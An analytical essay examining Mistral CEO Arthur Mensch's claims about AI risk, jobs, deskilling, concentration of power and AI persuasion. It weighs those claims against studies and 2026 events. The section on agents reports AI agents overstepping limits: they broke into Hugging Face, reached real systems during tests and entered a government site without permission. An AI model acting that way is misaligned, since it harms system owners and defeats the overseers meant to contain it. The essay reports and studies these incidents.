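# Arthur Mensch on AI and jobs, concentration of power, and cultural homogenization

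## Who Mensch is and why he ranks other risks above loss of control

Arthur Mensch is a French engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of the AI developer Mistral AI. He is an outspoken critic of his industry's warnings about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. He worries more about what AI does to work, including deskilling, in which people's own abilities weaken because machines now do the task. He also fears concentration of power, in which a few companies can set the terms on which everyone else gets AI, information or digital services, and cultural homogenization, the loss of variety in language, values and ways of thinking across societies.

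Mensch is a Parisian who was 34 when Soufi (2026) profiled him in September in *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA*. He entered École Polytechnique, an elite French engineering school, in 2011, and later worked at Google DeepMind's Paris laboratory. On 28 April 2023 he founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former Meta engineers. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that they had founded it to counter an oligopoly, which their time at the big American firms had convinced them was forming (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, gives a less political account, in which the launch of ChatGPT inspired Mensch to build a similar product for the French market.

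### Mistral's business

Mistral makes language models and the software around them. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to produce sequences of tokens, the small units of text or other data that it reads and writes. Mensch told the deputies that a token may be a few letters of a word, a digit, a few pixels or a very short sound. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights. Mistral became known for open-weight models, whose weights others can download, run and modify.

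Mistral earns part of its income by hosting models on its own machines and billing by the token. One model costs clients €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. Mistral also installs its software on clients' own computers for a licence fee and builds applications with them. Many of these applications use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software with limited supervision. The clients are mostly large companies and public bodies, including BNP Paribas, Stellantis, TotalEnergies, the French employment service and the armed forces ministry. In May Mensch said that Mistral had 1,000 staff, would spend €1 billion on research that year and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of it. About 75% of sales were in Europe, and he said the consumer business was not significant.

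Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026. By November it was valued at $24 billion, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), which also reports that the French state holds an indirect stake and that Mensch is preparing a stock-market listing. The company launched its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. Lausson (2026), in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts*, reported that the company released the model's trillion parameters for download on 29 October. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, reckons that the model made France third in the world in AI power, behind the United States and China. Mistral therefore trails the makers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Mensch puts the gap at "a few months".

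### What he has said about extreme risks

In 2023, soon after Mistral released its first model, Mensch responded at a conference to a complaint about it. Sifted reported that the model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused to do. Mensch said this was no mistake. He described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and said that people can write malware in a programming language too. A programming language has no aims of its own, and on this view the user is to blame for any harm.

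His best-known remark on the subject, from April 2024, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs tasks as well as people do or better. Mensch told the *New York Times*, as Hogg relays, that his industry's fascination with AGI was "very religious". "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that he did not believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. He already took the effect on workers more seriously, though his view of employment has since changed.

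By 2026 Mensch was warning about AI's influence over what people think rather than loss of control. In January he told students at École Polytechnique, his old school, that AI systems have ten times the power of influence of social networks, according to the school's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). If two entities owned the portals through which people get information, he said, they would have a power "to control thought" that democracy could not survive.

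A month later he turned this into an attack on his competitors. At the AI summit in New Delhi, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, "The Adolescence of Technology". When *Le Monde* asked Mensch about both men for its article *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he said such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics". He called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the real risk in the near future was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote".

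Mensch has since changed the accusation more than once. In June he spoke of a "marketing of fear". According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In late September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the remark alongside that month's series of safety incidents. He also played down apocalyptic risks on French radio on 8 October, while presenting Large 4, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

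### The argument, premise by premise

The New Delhi statement is the fullest version of his case. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Extreme risks, such as AI wiping out humanity, are science fiction.
2. Influence over opinions and votes is a real risk in the near future.
3. The people who warn of extreme risks own the tools that could exert this influence.
4. So the warnings are, for the most part, deliberate diversions.

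Mensch's ranking depends mostly on his view that loss of control is "science fiction", and the reasons he has given for that view are uneven. His argument from atheism is weak because it describes the mood of people who talk about AGI, and an atheist can believe that a machine will one day match people at most tasks. He gave a better argument in January, when he told the students that engineers can build systems that write code but do not yet know how to build ones that understand humans, deal with the physical world or grasp the physics of materials. Others can check that claim about capability, but it could soon be out of date, and Mensch himself expects his models to become far better at mathematics within months. His use of the word "still" also concedes that his dismissal is about the present and may not hold later.

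There is also a problem with what Mensch puts under the heading. Amodei's essay covers the use of AI to make biological weapons as well as AI that escapes control. A biological attack of this kind requires a malicious person and a capable, compliant model, but the model doesn't need a will of its own. Mensch accepts that cyberattacks can follow the same pattern. *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code*, published by The Decoder, reports that he told the parliamentary inquiry that current models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, and that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's. So he grants that strangers can do serious harm with the models now on sale. He reasonably doubts that this would lead to catastrophe, but calling it science fiction does not show where the harm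 would stop.

The claim about influence has more support, since people already take advice and news from chatbots and experiments have tested whether chatbots change opinions. But Mensch's version is partly a forecast. He gave no measurement to support his figure of ten times the influence of social networks, and his warning about thought control applied only if two entities owned the portals. That danger depends on how the market develops over the coming years, which makes it more like the warnings he dismisses than his contrast suggests. Even if influence is a serious problem this year, loss of control could still become one later.

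The charge is accurate for Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, but it is a poor fit for others who are raising the alarm. Hogg's article mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has left Google and has long predicted that AI will outsmart people as part of a wider disaster. Constantin mentions a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". Neither has an AI assistant to sell, so the interest that chief executives share is not a good explanation for the alarm as a whole.

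Mensch concludes that the warnings are diversions and "very deliberately crafted". This is a claim about intention, and he offered no evidence for it beyond the overlap between the people who give the warnings and the people who own the technology. His account of the motive also changed. In February he said the purpose was to draw attention away from political influence, in June to get rules that shut out competitors, and in September to hide carelessness. A company could have all of these motives, but asking for strict rules on its own industry invites scrutiny, which conflicts with the aim of avoiding attention. The charge of negligence is even harder to reconcile with his calling the danger "science fiction", because nobody can be negligent about a danger that does not exist.

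Some of his rivals' actions are also expensive. The day before the CNBC interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it did not meet the company's safety standards. Amodei had urged the labs to improve their models more slowly. Either step could have had a commercial motive, but cancelling a flagship product costs a company more than giving a speech.

### Motive, applied to both sides

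Even if someone proved the motive behind a warning, that would not show whether the warning is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word, and then it is a reason to look for other evidence.

Like Mensch, others have questioned technology companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei answered similar criticism from the investor Gavin Baker with a long public defence of how Anthropic approaches regulation and talks about risk.

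Mensch does badly on the same test. Hogg noticed in 2024 that he was asking for light regulation in Europe, which "might explain some of the CEO's motivations" for dismissing the more alarming predictions. Similarly, Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, wrote in July that Mensch's warning that closed AI providers keep their customers' data and compete with them was a pitch that "ends at Mistral's door". A slowdown would also hurt Mistral, which is trying to catch up. Fear of a few American firms steering public opinion helps Mistral as the main European alternative, and since it has little consumer business, rules on persuasive chatbots would hurt it less than OpenAI. Mensch may still be right about influence, but his sincerity is as poor evidence as Altman's, and their claims need other support.

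### A dispute about ranking

Mensch accuses Amodei, among others, of diverting attention from nearer risks by warning of extreme ones. The charge is less convincing because Amodei's essay covers both. Besides AI systems that act against human wishes and the use of AI for mass destruction, it has separate parts on the use of AI to seize power and on economic disruption, including job losses. Amodei counts AI companies among those who might seize power and says they could use their products to manipulate their own users, which is very nearly Mensch's warning.

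Mensch and Amodei largely agree on what the risks are but rank them differently, and the ranking has practical consequences. Someone who worries most that a few companies will shape what everybody reads has good reason to want more companies, including Mistral, to catch up quickly. But to someone who fears loss of control, each new frontier developer is another team that has to contain its systems under pressure from its competitors. Amodei asks the labs to slow down, but Mistral has no plans to do so. Mensch told CNBC that its next generation of models would close the gap with the American labs "very significantly".

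### Agents that do what nobody expects

Events in summer 2026 made it harder to treat loss of control as fiction. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Constantin also reports that Anthropic described three occasions when its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems, and that in September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission.

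Mensch acknowledges that such things happen. Agents with a lot of tools are "very dynamic", he told CNBC, "so they can go and do things that you do not expect". He concludes that companies need systems that can contain their agents, and Mistral supplies its clients with software to monitor theirs. On this view, an agent that gets loose is a failure by the developer who built it or the operator who ran it, and the remedy is better engineering and closer supervision, which don't require anyone to stop building.

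This differs considerably from his 2023 comparison of models to a programming language, which does only what the programmer writes. It is also a sensible account of who should answer for the damage. But it doesn't adequately answer people who worry about loss of control, because an incident can result from negligence and still be a loss of control. The harder question is whether a careful developer could have prevented it. The cases come from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests either that two of the leading labs are careless in the same way or that containing capable agents is difficult. If containment is difficult, Mistral will face the same problem as its own models improve, and Mensch already advertises Large 4 as able to work for hours on end.

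His testimony in May also gives reason to doubt supervision. He said Mistral's systems leave important decisions to people, and that about ten designers work on how to keep those people informed. He added that this was not easy, because humans tend to be a little lazy and think less the more the machine does for them. He also called autonomous military systems indispensable for deterrence, and said it was for the armed forces to decide how to use what Mistral supplies. The company has even less control over open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded Large 4 can run agents on it without Mistral's monitoring software, and whoever runs the copy is responsible for containing them.

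## Jobs: from lost skills to value moving from labour to capital

The agents that Mensch wants companies to supervise also do work that companies used to pay people for. People often conflate three claims about the consequences that need separate evidence: that jobs disappear, that workers lose skills, and that income moves from workers to the owners of machines. A worker can lose skills and keep the job, and income can move to the owners even if nobody is dismissed or takes a pay cut. Mensch has made all three claims, but at different times.

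### From "more rewarding" work to an "explosive" situation

Mensch made none of these claims in May 2024. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he predicted that within three to five years tools would do many mundane tasks, or speed them up. People would be free for what models could not do, such as managing relationships, thinking creatively and inventing new ideas, and work "should be more rewarding". Later that month he spoke to the French Senate's economic affairs committee. In an exchange reproduced in *The hearing of the head of Mistral AI goes off the rails* (2026), he asked for looser labour law so that a start-up could hire from a competitor within ten days. In return, he said, well-paid staff might have a little less protection. He was talking about a labour market in which skilled people have plenty of offers.

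By June 2025, Mensch was more worried about deskilling than about job losses. Amodei had forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Mensch told *The Times* that this was "very much of an overstatement" and that Amodei liked to "spread fear" as a marketing tactic, according to Business Insider's *Mistral AI CEO says AI's biggest threat is people getting lazy* (2025). He expected office jobs to change and to include "more relational tasks", which are hard to automate. The risk he saw was that people who relied on AI to find information would grow lazy and take its output as the truth. He thought designers could avoid this by making sure "that you keep the human active".

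In January 2026 he told students at École Polytechnique that his generation of engineers had "more or less succeeded in commoditizing its own profession". He advised them to learn to use AI, but also to do without it completely, because working without a computer was still important for learning to reason.

Mensch testified under oath to the parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he spoke of job destruction, some occupations almost disappearing, a possible rise in unemployment in some fields, and value moving from labour to capital. He called the situation "quite explosive", a description that also covered competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit in digital services. He mentioned job destruction twice and softened it immediately each time, first to "a modification of existing jobs" and then to very rapid changes in the structure of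 employment. He also said that people adapt fairly fast, and he gave no figure for job losses.

Even with the hedges, this differs greatly from his position a year earlier. The technology had changed in the meantime. Mensch told the deputies that handing a task to an agent for a whole day had been possible for only six months. Mistral's engineers no longer wrote code. He said they had gone from craftsmen to managers who describe what they want and leave the writing to agents. An engineer working alone could go ten or twenty times faster, while a team of five gained less because its members still had to talk to each other. He added that people, himself included, had loved the craft. This fits poorly with his 2024 forecast that machines would take the mundane tasks, since at his own company they took one that the engineers enjoyed.

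What he told the deputies about laziness, and about design as the remedy, was what he had told *The Times* a year earlier.

Mensch's statements are hardest to reconcile on customer service. In January, according to École Polytechnique's English translation, he listed it with healthcare among the professions in which AI has "a minor role to play". In May he said that some of his clients' customer-service departments had become five times as productive. The translator may have blurred the January remark, or Mensch may have been thinking of the relational side of the work. If the translation is right, he changed his view of the occupation in less than four months. Higher productivity is also likely to reduce the number of jobs in customer service. When software gets cheaper, people find new uses for it, but companies don't want more complaints to answer, so if their staff deal with each one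 in a fifth of the time, they will need far fewer staff.

Sam Altman moved the other way two weeks after the hearing, saying he had been wrong about how quickly AI would bring mass job cuts, especially for office workers, according to *« Je suis ravi de m'être trompé »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). A week before the hearing, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI, had advised people to ignore chief executives on this subject and listen to economists. He said executives have "a vested interest" in making their own products look powerful (Fortune, 2026). Mensch had said much the same about Amodei. The criticism now applies to Mensch too, since he tells companies that they will soon spend a tenth of their payroll on the kind of product he sells.

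### The payroll arithmetic

The figure of a tenth comes from Mistral, whose own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll. Mensch expects the whole of Europe to reach the same level within three or four years. His rule of thumb is that a client generally buys a technology only if the supplier takes no more than half of the value the technology creates, so if the client pays 10, the technology must be worth at least 20. He repeated the rule to CNBC in June, saying in *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026) that customers have to get about two euros back for every euro they spend on tokens, because otherwise "the entire thing is going to collapse".

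To see who gets what, take an employer with a payroll of 100. Suppose that the business produces 150 after paying for materials, which leaves 50 for the owners. (The 150 is an assumption made for the example, and the other figures follow from Mensch's.)

| | Before AI | With AI, output fixed | With AI, output grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| AI supplier | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners | 50 | 60 | 60 |
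| Total | 150 | 150 | 170 |
| Workers' share | 67% | 53% | 59% |

If output stays fixed, the gain of 20 has to come from cutting the payroll, which at unchanged wages means cutting a fifth of the jobs. The supplier takes 10 and the owners keep 10. If output grows, everyone keeps their job and the same staff produce 20 more. The supplier again takes 10, and the other 10 is open to bargaining. In the table, it goes to the owners, but some of it could go to higher pay or lower prices.

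The owners end up with 60 in both cases, so on these figures they have no financial reason to prefer growth to job cuts. Their choice will depend on whether they can sell the extra output.

The workers' share also falls in both cases. Even if they got all of the remaining 10 in higher pay, they would have 110 out of 170, or about 65%, down from 67%, leaving out the wages the supplier pays its own staff. So Mensch's claim about labour and capital doesn't depend on his claim about job destruction. Income shifts because the employer now buys some of the work it used to buy only from people from a supplier that employs few of them. Mensch said at the Paris Air Forum in June that part of value creation "is shifting from the human brain to data centers", according to the transcript *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026). He fears that in Europe, most of the supplier's 10 would also leave the continent.

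The figure of 20 is the weak point, because Mensch inferred it from what a sensible buyer would insist on rather than measuring it, and buyers can be wrong. When the host of the Air Forum asked about productivity, Guillaume Faury, the head of Airbus, who was sitting beside Mensch, said, "We don't have productivity gains yet." Airbus had tried many uses of generative AI and had probably spent more than it gained, he said, although he thought the potential was enormous. Mensch replied that gains come soonest where the work is entirely virtual. An agent that writes software learns within five or ten minutes whether its code works, but an aircraft designer has to wait for much longer simulations. An average of 20 could therefore hide very large gains in some departments and none in others.

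Mensch also uses the term "productivity gain" loosely. He calls the saving of 20 a productivity gain of 20%, but if each worker produces 20% more per hour, an employer who wants the same output can cut hours by only a sixth. That saves about 17, so a supplier who charges 10 takes 60% of the saving, more than Mensch's rule allows.

The total is still very large. Mensch puts Europe's wages at around €9 trillion a year, and entry-level office staff earn only a small part of that. If employers used the whole gain to cut jobs, more jobs could be lost than in the forecast he dismissed in 2025. He does not expect that, because he thinks some of the gain will go to growth. He has not said how much, and the number of jobs at stake depends on that share.

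### More code, few more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Software ought to be the best case for Mensch, who told CNBC that coding is what works today.

Most of the gain is lost before the software reaches customers, which counts against using one engineer's speed as a guide to what an employer earns. This doesn't refute what Mensch says about individual engineers, and he told the deputies himself that big companies must clear organisational bottlenecks before they see the gains they hope for. A 30% increase in releases would be a good result if customers paid for them. If customers don't want more software, the employer is in the fixed-output column of the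 table, where the only way to recover the cost of AI is to spend less on staff.

Mensch, by contrast, reported that Mistral had doubled its productivity in six months, and that clients had earned €50 million in some uses because their machines worked better. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked for macroeconomic studies, Mensch said there were not many yet because agents were too new. His figures come from a supplier and its satisfied customers, and they leave out companies that bought AI and got little from it.

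### Who has lost work so far

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do and followed employment in each age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. They revised the figure to 16% that November. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and pay hardly changed.

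These are the entry-level jobs that Amodei had warned about, so if the result is right, Mensch was too dismissive in June 2025. But the fall is much smaller than the half Amodei warned of, and a relative fall can happen when employers hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

A rival explanation is that American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and ended a hiring boom at technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot produce their result. They also found it when they excluded technology firms. This answers much of the objection, but a firm that is short of money may still stop hiring junior programmers before anyone else, with or without AI.

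Studies of the wider labour market found much smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) examined how fast the mix of US occupations was changing and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the ADP result, because young people in exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that a large fall in their employment barely shows in the total.

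In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, far below the 20% in Mensch's arithmetic, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached them as higher pay. This is the most direct evidence there is on the bargaining over the remaining 10 in the example, and it suggests that workers would get very little.

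These studies support what Mensch said in 2025 about mass job loss, except among the young. They can't confirm or refute what he said in 2026, because he dates the change to agents that can work all day, which he says arrived around November 2025. The Danish surveys are from 2023 and 2024, and the American figures stop before the agents had time to affect hiring. His evidence for the period since then comes from his own company, his clients' reports and a forecast.

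### Testing the claim about skills

There is better evidence for deskilling, the danger Mensch has stressed for longest. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors used the system for only some examinations. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without the system.

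A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but deskilling may not be the whole cause, because the researchers compared two periods rather than running a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The doctors carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so they may have been more tired or hurried. Perhaps the later patients also had fewer adenomas, since even with the AI's help the doctors found them in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate.

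*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to the laziness that Mensch describes. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. But the survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking, and it cannot show that trusting the AI made them think less. They may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway.

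A randomised trial avoids that problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, which saved them about two minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The trial shows that beginners learn less with an assistant, which is the reason behind Mensch's advice to students. It does not show that experts forget what they know. The sample was also small, and the quiz came straight after the task, so the trial did not measure skills over a career.

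Participants who left the coding to the assistant tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things tended to score 65% or more. They chose how to use it, so the more curious may simply have been better learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's design affects learning. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers. They did 127% better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

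This is good support for Mensch's belief that designers can prevent deskilling, at least in a classroom. Preventing it is harder in an office. A school wants its students to learn, but an employer who pays 10 for AI wants 20 back, mostly in saved time, and an assistant that makes staff work things out for themselves uses up some of that time. Agents that run all day sharpen the conflict, because their usefulness depends on nobody having to follow each step.

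Mistral's engineers can judge what their agents write because they spent years writing code themselves. Their successors will need another way to learn that skill, and fewer will get the chance to learn it at work if employers also hire fewer people in their early twenties.

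## A few companies with power over economies and opinion

In Mensch's payroll example, an AI supplier collects 10 for every 100 that an employer spends on wages. He expects a handful of suppliers, nearly all from outside Europe, to collect that money across the continent. He also fears that they will own the assistants people use to find information, which would give them power over opinion as well as prices. The two claims need separate evidence, since a company can overcharge its customers without influencing their opinions. Mensch has not settled on a number of companies. He warned students about two in January 2026 and spoke of three or four in New Delhi a month later.

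### How Mensch thinks an oligopoly forms

Mensch set out the economics in his May testimony, in the Assemblée nationale record. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $50 billion over five years. The company that builds it wants to take in $100 billion, and because customers expect to keep half the value, it has to create $200 billion of value for them. Mensch said the industry was not quite there yet. Companies spend the money anyway because of what they expect to follow:

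1. The companies with the most capital buy chips and electricity before customers ask for them.
2. When demand arrives, they have the capacity to serve it, so they win the customers.
3. Once they hold both supply and demand, they raise their prices and margins.
4. The profits pay for research in their home country.

European companies are badly placed to compete. Mensch pointed out that Europe has about sixty telecoms operators and the United States three, so each American operator can put far more money into AI. American start-ups sell to one another, then to these very large companies, and are already big by the time they reach Europe. Supplying electricity for AI would not help Europe much, because it makes up only about 10% of the cost of producing tokens.

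Mensch bases his two-year deadline on the supply of electricity. France has an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and he expects the richest companies to take most of it within two years. After that, anyone who wants more will have to wait for new power stations. He told the deputies that Europe had to start investing hundreds of billions of dollars immediately, and ended the hearing by warning that France would otherwise become "a vassal state". Mistral's target is one gigawatt by 2029, after the deadline, and he called that target insufficient.

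The first two steps describe what is already happening. Mensch says the big American cloud companies supply 80% of Europe's digital services. The rise in prices is a forecast, and it depends on customers being unable to leave. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese opinion column, reports that one of Mistral's own customers, the German search engine Ecosia, switched to Chinese open-weight models, which it runs on European servers, and halved its costs. As long as customers can switch like this, no company can charge much more for routine AI work. Prices for the best models could still rise, because fewer companies make them.

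Mensch has also given conflicting accounts of whether the investors will get their money back. In January he told students at École Polytechnique that AI was in an "industrial bubble", in which returns would take longer than investors hoped, and that a panic could cut off private capital. In May he told the deputies that there was no bubble, because customers wanted more tokens than suppliers could produce. If he was right in January, some of the companies may run out of money before they can raise prices, and their rivals could then buy data centres cheaply.

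### Three totals for the same spending

Mensch gave the deputies two totals for what Europe will spend on AI each year, about €1 trillion and €8 trillion. (The transcript has "trilliards", by which Mensch means thousands of billions.) He gave the larger total both for 400 gigawatts of computing power and for 400 million people at €10,000 each, but €10,000 times 400 million is only €4 trillion. His starting points therefore lead to three different totals:

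| Starting point | Calculation | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 10% of Europe's wage bill | about €1 trillion |
| People | €10,000 for each of 400 million people | €4 trillion |
| Electricity | 400 gigawatts at €20 billion each | €8 trillion |

Eurostat's national accounts put total pay in the EU, including employers' social contributions, at close to €9 trillion a year, so the first figure is about right if employers spend a tenth of payroll on AI. The second is much too high because it assumes 400 million workers, which is most of the EU's population, including children and pensioners. Only about 220 million people in the EU have jobs, and €10,000 for each of them comes to €2.2 trillion.

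That is still more than twice the payroll figure, because €10,000 is a tenth of the cost only for an employee who costs €100,000 a year. This may be realistic for an AI engineer in Paris, but the European average is nearer €40,000.

The third figure is double the second because Mensch switched from costs to revenue. He estimates that each person will need one kilowatt of computing power, at €10,000 a year. That equals €10 billion per gigawatt, which he says is the supplier's cost. The supplier sells the gigawatt's output for €20 billion.

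The 400 gigawatts are also implausible. Using that much power all year would take about 3,500 terawatt-hours, more than the EU now generates in a year. Mensch put the investment needed at 20 trillion, roughly the EU's annual economic output.

The payroll figure is therefore the one to use, and it is enough to support his point about trade. According to Mensch, European companies already pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year. If another €900 billion or so all went abroad, that bill would more than quadruple.

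But the lower figure makes his two-year deadline less plausible. At €20 billion per gigawatt, €900 billion pays for about 45 gigawatts across Europe. Mensch put France's share at a tenth, or 4.5 gigawatts, which is about half of its current electricity surplus. American companies could use up the surplus in two years only by building far more capacity in France than French customers need. They might, since French electricity is plentiful and low-carbon, but Mensch did not show that they would.

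### The suspension of June 2026

Mensch also told the deputies that anyone who relies on AI for essential services must make sure nobody can cut off access. A month later, Anthropic customers lost access to its two most capable models.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a few trusted partners had Mythos, for cyberdefence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official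 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The US government imposed the export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same ones. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

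Some American organisations got Mythos back after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and Fable returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

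In an interview with Nolan (2026) for *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". He is right that access can end within hours, and European customers had no say in the decision. But the damage was limited. Anthropic's other models stayed available, American customers lost Fable too, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

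It is also poor evidence about oligopoly, because Anthropic didn't want to cut anyone off. The power belonged to the US government, which could have given the same order to twenty American developers as easily as to three. A European hospital could protect itself from such an order by using a supplier under European law or running a model on its own computers, but more competition among American companies would not protect it.

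But Mistral's hosted models carry a similar risk for customers outside France. Mensch told the deputies that export controls also apply to Mistral because its technology has military uses.

### Testing "ten times"

Mensch told the students in January that Google had a 95% monopoly on how people reach information. AI assistants are taking over that role, and people also feel empathy towards them, so he thinks they influence opinion ten times as much as social networks do.

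Several large experiments have measured how much conversations with AI change political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports on experiments in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions about 40% more than a short message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 about 50% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained. The researchers estimated that a model using all the most effective techniques would move people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

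*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research had found for campaign advertisements. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

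So these experiments give ratios of about one and a half against written messages and four against advertisements, but neither included a social network. Studies of social networks use different measures, and their results vary. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott et al., 2024) found that paying users to leave one of the platforms for six weeks had close to zero effect on polarisation and on opinions of the candidates. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) found that turning on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks made users' opinions on some issues more conservative.

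Nothing in this research supports "ten times". If the effect of social networks is close to zero, the ratio could be almost any number and would mean little. Mensch's general claim that a conversation persuades better than a text is better supported.

Even that calls for caution, because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade and paid people to take part. People who ask an assistant for a recipe or a news summary don't face such a campaign. The assistant's owner would have to decide to run one, or to let a bias through, and would risk discovery because journalists and researchers can ask the assistant the same questions.

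Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Many organisations can therefore obtain persuasive models, and open weights make them available to more. But only a few companies have the audience, so Mensch was right to worry about who owns the "information portals". Breaking their hold would take rival assistants that the public uses, and Mistral sells mostly to companies and public bodies. It could succeed with those customers without changing where voters get their information.

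### "Build or surrender"

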